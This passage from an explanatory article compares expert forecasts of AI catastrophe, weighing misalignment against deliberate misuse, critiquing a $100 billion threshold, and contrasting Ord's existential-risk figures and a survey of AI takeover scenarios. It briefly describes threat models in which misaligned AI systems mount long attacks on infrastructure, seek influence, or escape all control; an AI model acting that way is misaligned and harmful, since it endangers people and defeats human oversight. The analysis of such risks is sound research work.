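The experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about the worst outcomes, so an average of their answers doesn't represent what any of them believes. On misalignment, one expected that by 2030 AI could do a week or two of an engineer's work by itself, and that misaligned systems could use this ability for long attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each doing limited damage as it pursued profit or users' attention. A third doubted that AI has goals of its own.

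They also gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack might have raised their estimates for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, or both, depending on how they classified it.

The threshold is a bigger problem than any of this. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe, although the two are far from equal. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth the cost. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 130 times lower than the one for deaths.

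One expert calculated that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion in lost pay would count as "catastrophic harm", even in an otherwise flourishing world. Another thought cyberattacks already cost more than the threshold. If many of the experts reasoned this way, part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks reflects expensive crime that is already happening. The NotPetya attack, which cost about $10 billion, would still count only as "severe".

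### Earlier estimates, and how the threshold changes the ranking

Earlier estimates, which considered only existential catastrophes, ranked misalignment as the greatest risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and about one in 1,000 from nuclear war. He described these as rough personal judgements. His pandemic figure includes accidents as well as attacks, which implies that he considered the risk from misaligned AI more than three times the risk from deliberate biological attack. He did not estimate the risk from misuse of AI separately.

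A year later, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it happened. They wrote to 135 people, and 75 replied. The survey described three kinds of disaster involving misaligned systems: a single superintelligence with the wrong goals, many systems that seek influence, and a gradual drift towards goals that are easy to measure but wrong. It also included a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

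On average, the researchers considered the five scenarios roughly equally likely, although individuals disagreed a great deal. Equal shares would give misalignment 60% of the total and deliberate misuse 20%. But people who have to divide a probability among several categories tend to spread it too evenly. If the survey had offered one category for misalignment and three for misuse (by terrorists, by states and by company insiders), misuse might well have received the larger share.

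Ord's estimates and the Delphi study's can both be reasonable because they concern harms of very different sizes. Ord's one in ten risk from unaligned AI comes to about 0.5% every five years if spread evenly over a century, and his one in 30 risk from engineered pandemics comes to about 0.17%. The Delphi experts' estimates for catastrophes in general were about 17% for misalignment and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. If all these numbers were right, about one in 32 catastrophes from misalignment would be existential, compared with one in 124 from deliberate attacks. Attacks would then be more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, but less likely to cause an existential one.

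This arithmetic is very crude. It combines different people's estimates from different years, uses engineered pandemics to stand in for all AI-assisted attacks, and assumes that the risk from AI is spread evenly over the century, which Ord doesn't believe. But the direction of the result makes sense, because most attacks would leave survivors and an AI that had escaped all control might not.

Whether power centralisation counts as a catastrophe depends even more on the definition. A permanent dictatorship might kill relatively few people and so fall below any threshold based on deaths, but Ord would still count it as an existential catastrophe. On the Delphi study's scale, "authoritarian lock-in" ranks equal to a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues suggest a hundred million might be closer.
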